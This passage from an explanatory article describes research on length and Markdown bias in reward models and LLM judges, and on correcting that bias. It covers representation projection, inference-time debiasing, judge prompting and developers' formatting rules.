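Retraining is expensive, so other researchers change how an existing reward model computes its scores. Before it gives a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these numbers for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that roughly stands for length. They then removed the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

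$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The researchers corrected reward models for the effects of length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of options, but not lists. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the length correction reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Across five reward models, it lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

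Several of the newer reward models were already biased against long answers. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a bias toward length, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one. Removing the direction for length also reduced this bias, because it weakens a penalty for length as well as a bonus. A developer could try removing the direction for lists from a reward model that had learned to penalize them.

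The method didn't work for every bias. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from agreeing with users who were wrong, the models also agreed less with users who were right, or got worse in other ways. A preference for lists might be just as hard to separate from the ability to recognise well-organised answers. If so, removing the preference would lower accuracy, but the drop would only show how the model had learned to recognise good answers, not whether readers need the lists.

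Correcting for length alone can also reverse which style a reward model scores higher. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a correction that estimates how the reward varies with length and subtracts that part. They applied it to the reward model FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, where responses in the richer style are longer and use Markdown.

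| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the richer style | 88.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrong answer has the richer style | 49.8% | 80.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 71.3% | 71.3% |

Before the correction, the model did much better when the correct answer had the richer style, but afterwards it did much better when the wrong answer had it. The overall accuracy does not show this change.

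Shinoda and colleagues' own method is gentler. They used 500 examples to find the individual units in a reward model whose activity rises or falls most closely with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. When the model scores a new answer, they fix those units, less than 2% of the total, at their typical values. They left lists for future work.

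In one example, the question is why leaves change colour in autumn. A long answer with bold text credits an invented "autumn hormone", while a short, plain answer gives the real reason. FsfairX scored the false answer 0.016 higher than the true one without the correction, and 0.063 lower with it. Both gaps are tiny, but either is enough to determine which draft a chatbot keeps.

The correction didn't seem to make chatbots' answers worse. Shinoda and colleagues trained two chatbots on the choices of two reward models, with and without the correction. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the correction raised the win rate in three of the four combinations of chatbot and reward model and lowered it by 0.6 points in the other.

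But the correction removed very little of the formatting. In one combination, a chatbot's answers contained an average of 14.8 bold markers before training, 21.2 after training with the ordinary reward model and 20.1 after training with the corrected one. Most of the increase remained, so the win rates can't show whether the bold text was useful. GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward bold text also makes the win rates harder to interpret.

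### Asking judges to reason first

A better prompt can reduce an LLM judge's bias toward Markdown without retraining, but much of the bias remained in Soumik's tests. Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, one of which required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. That requirement reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Without ties, Gemini would still choose Markdown 80% of the time and Claude about 75%, far above the 57% for Soumik's two human annotators.

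Both models judged at least as well when their preference for Markdown shrank. On 400 pairs with human labels, Claude's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 65.2%, while Gemini's hardly changed (66.0% to 66.2%). On 200 pairs where the worse answer has some superficial appeal, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 87% and Gemini's stayed at 83.5%. Gemini's bias fell almost as much as Claude's, so Gemini should probably have improved too if the weaker bias had caused Claude's gains. More careful reasoning may have improved Claude's judgments in some way other than by reducing the bias.

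Results from another prompt support this reading. The prompt combined step-by-step analysis with a scoring guide and showed each pair in both orders. Claude's agreement with people rose further, to 69.5%, but its bias score for Markdown was 0.73, slightly higher than with the basic prompt. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less biased toward formatting, perhaps because formatting decides few of the comparisons in that test.

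Step-by-step analysis can also strengthen other preferences. When it used this analysis, GPT-4o went from almost neutral about length (−0.04) to favouring longer answers (+0.26), even though the extra text was mostly filler.

### Stripping the formatting or judging whether it fits

Soumik recommends that people who compare chatbots either put all answers into the same format before judging or tell the judge to ignore formatting. Neither was among the nine strategies tested in the study.

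Stripping the formatting suits the correctness standard. If both answers about leaves are plain text, the false one can't win because of its bullets. But stripping also removes any help the layout gave readers and some information, such as the order of numbered steps.

Stripping formatting before grading has another limitation when the scores are used to train a chatbot. Because the scores don't depend on layout, they give the chatbot no incentive to change it. Under the ideal formula for policy training, a chatbot that starts with lists in 80% of otherwise equal answers will still use them in 80% after training. Stripping would therefore keep training from adding more lists, but it wouldn't remove unnecessary lists the chatbot already uses.

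The alternative to removing the reward is to judge whether the format suits the request. Suppose half the requests are for recipes, where 80% of readers prefer a list, and half are for messages of condolence, where only 20% do. Readers prefer lists 50% of the time overall, so a grader with no bonus for lists would look unbiased. But matching readers' choices takes a bonus of about +1.39 for recipes and −1.39 for condolences, because the logistic function σ(1.39) is about 0.80. A grader that ignored layout would therefore underrate lists in recipes and overrate them in condolences.

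Judging fit is harder because someone has to decide what the request calls for. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user writes "I want to argue with you". The original answer agrees and asks for a topic. The rewritten answer has a heading, "Debate Guidelines", and a list of steps for arguing well. The automatic check rated the rewritten answer better than the original, so it discarded the pair. The rewritten answer does contain more information, but the user asked for an argument, not advice on how to have one.

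An LLM judge asked whether formatting suits a request could reintroduce its old preference for formatting in this way. Most of Soumik's judges favoured Markdown far less in creative writing than in mathematics, so their preferences depend somewhat on fit, but nobody has established that they favour formatting in the same cases as readers do. Testing this would take many requests for which most people prefer plain text.

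Developers could combine the two approaches by scoring the content of the stripped text and then adding a small, capped score for fit. If fit could add at most 0.2, the false list about leaves, which trails by 0.5 on content, would still lose. Fit could then decide the winner only when the answers were close in quality.

### A developer's written rules

Some developers also tell their chatbots directly when to use lists. Anthropic publishes its standing instructions for Claude in its chat app. In the May 2025 version for Claude Opus 4, it told the model to write reports, documents and explanations in prose, without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asked for a list. It also told Claude not to use lists in casual or empathetic conversations. Anthropic revises these instructions for new models, so its current rules may differ.

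The exception for users who ask for a list applies the preference standard, with the individual user as the judge. The rule about explanations is harder to justify by preference, because the French voters favoured lists most clearly in explanations. It makes more sense on a usefulness standard, since a list is most likely to leave out how its points are connected when it is used to explain something. The instructions don't give a reason, so this is only an interpretation.

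A company would probably write such a rule only if its chatbot otherwise used more lists than the company wanted. But the rule changes the chatbot's answers, not the graders. If developers then compare those answers using a judge that scores Markdown higher, the chatbot could lose points for following the rule.
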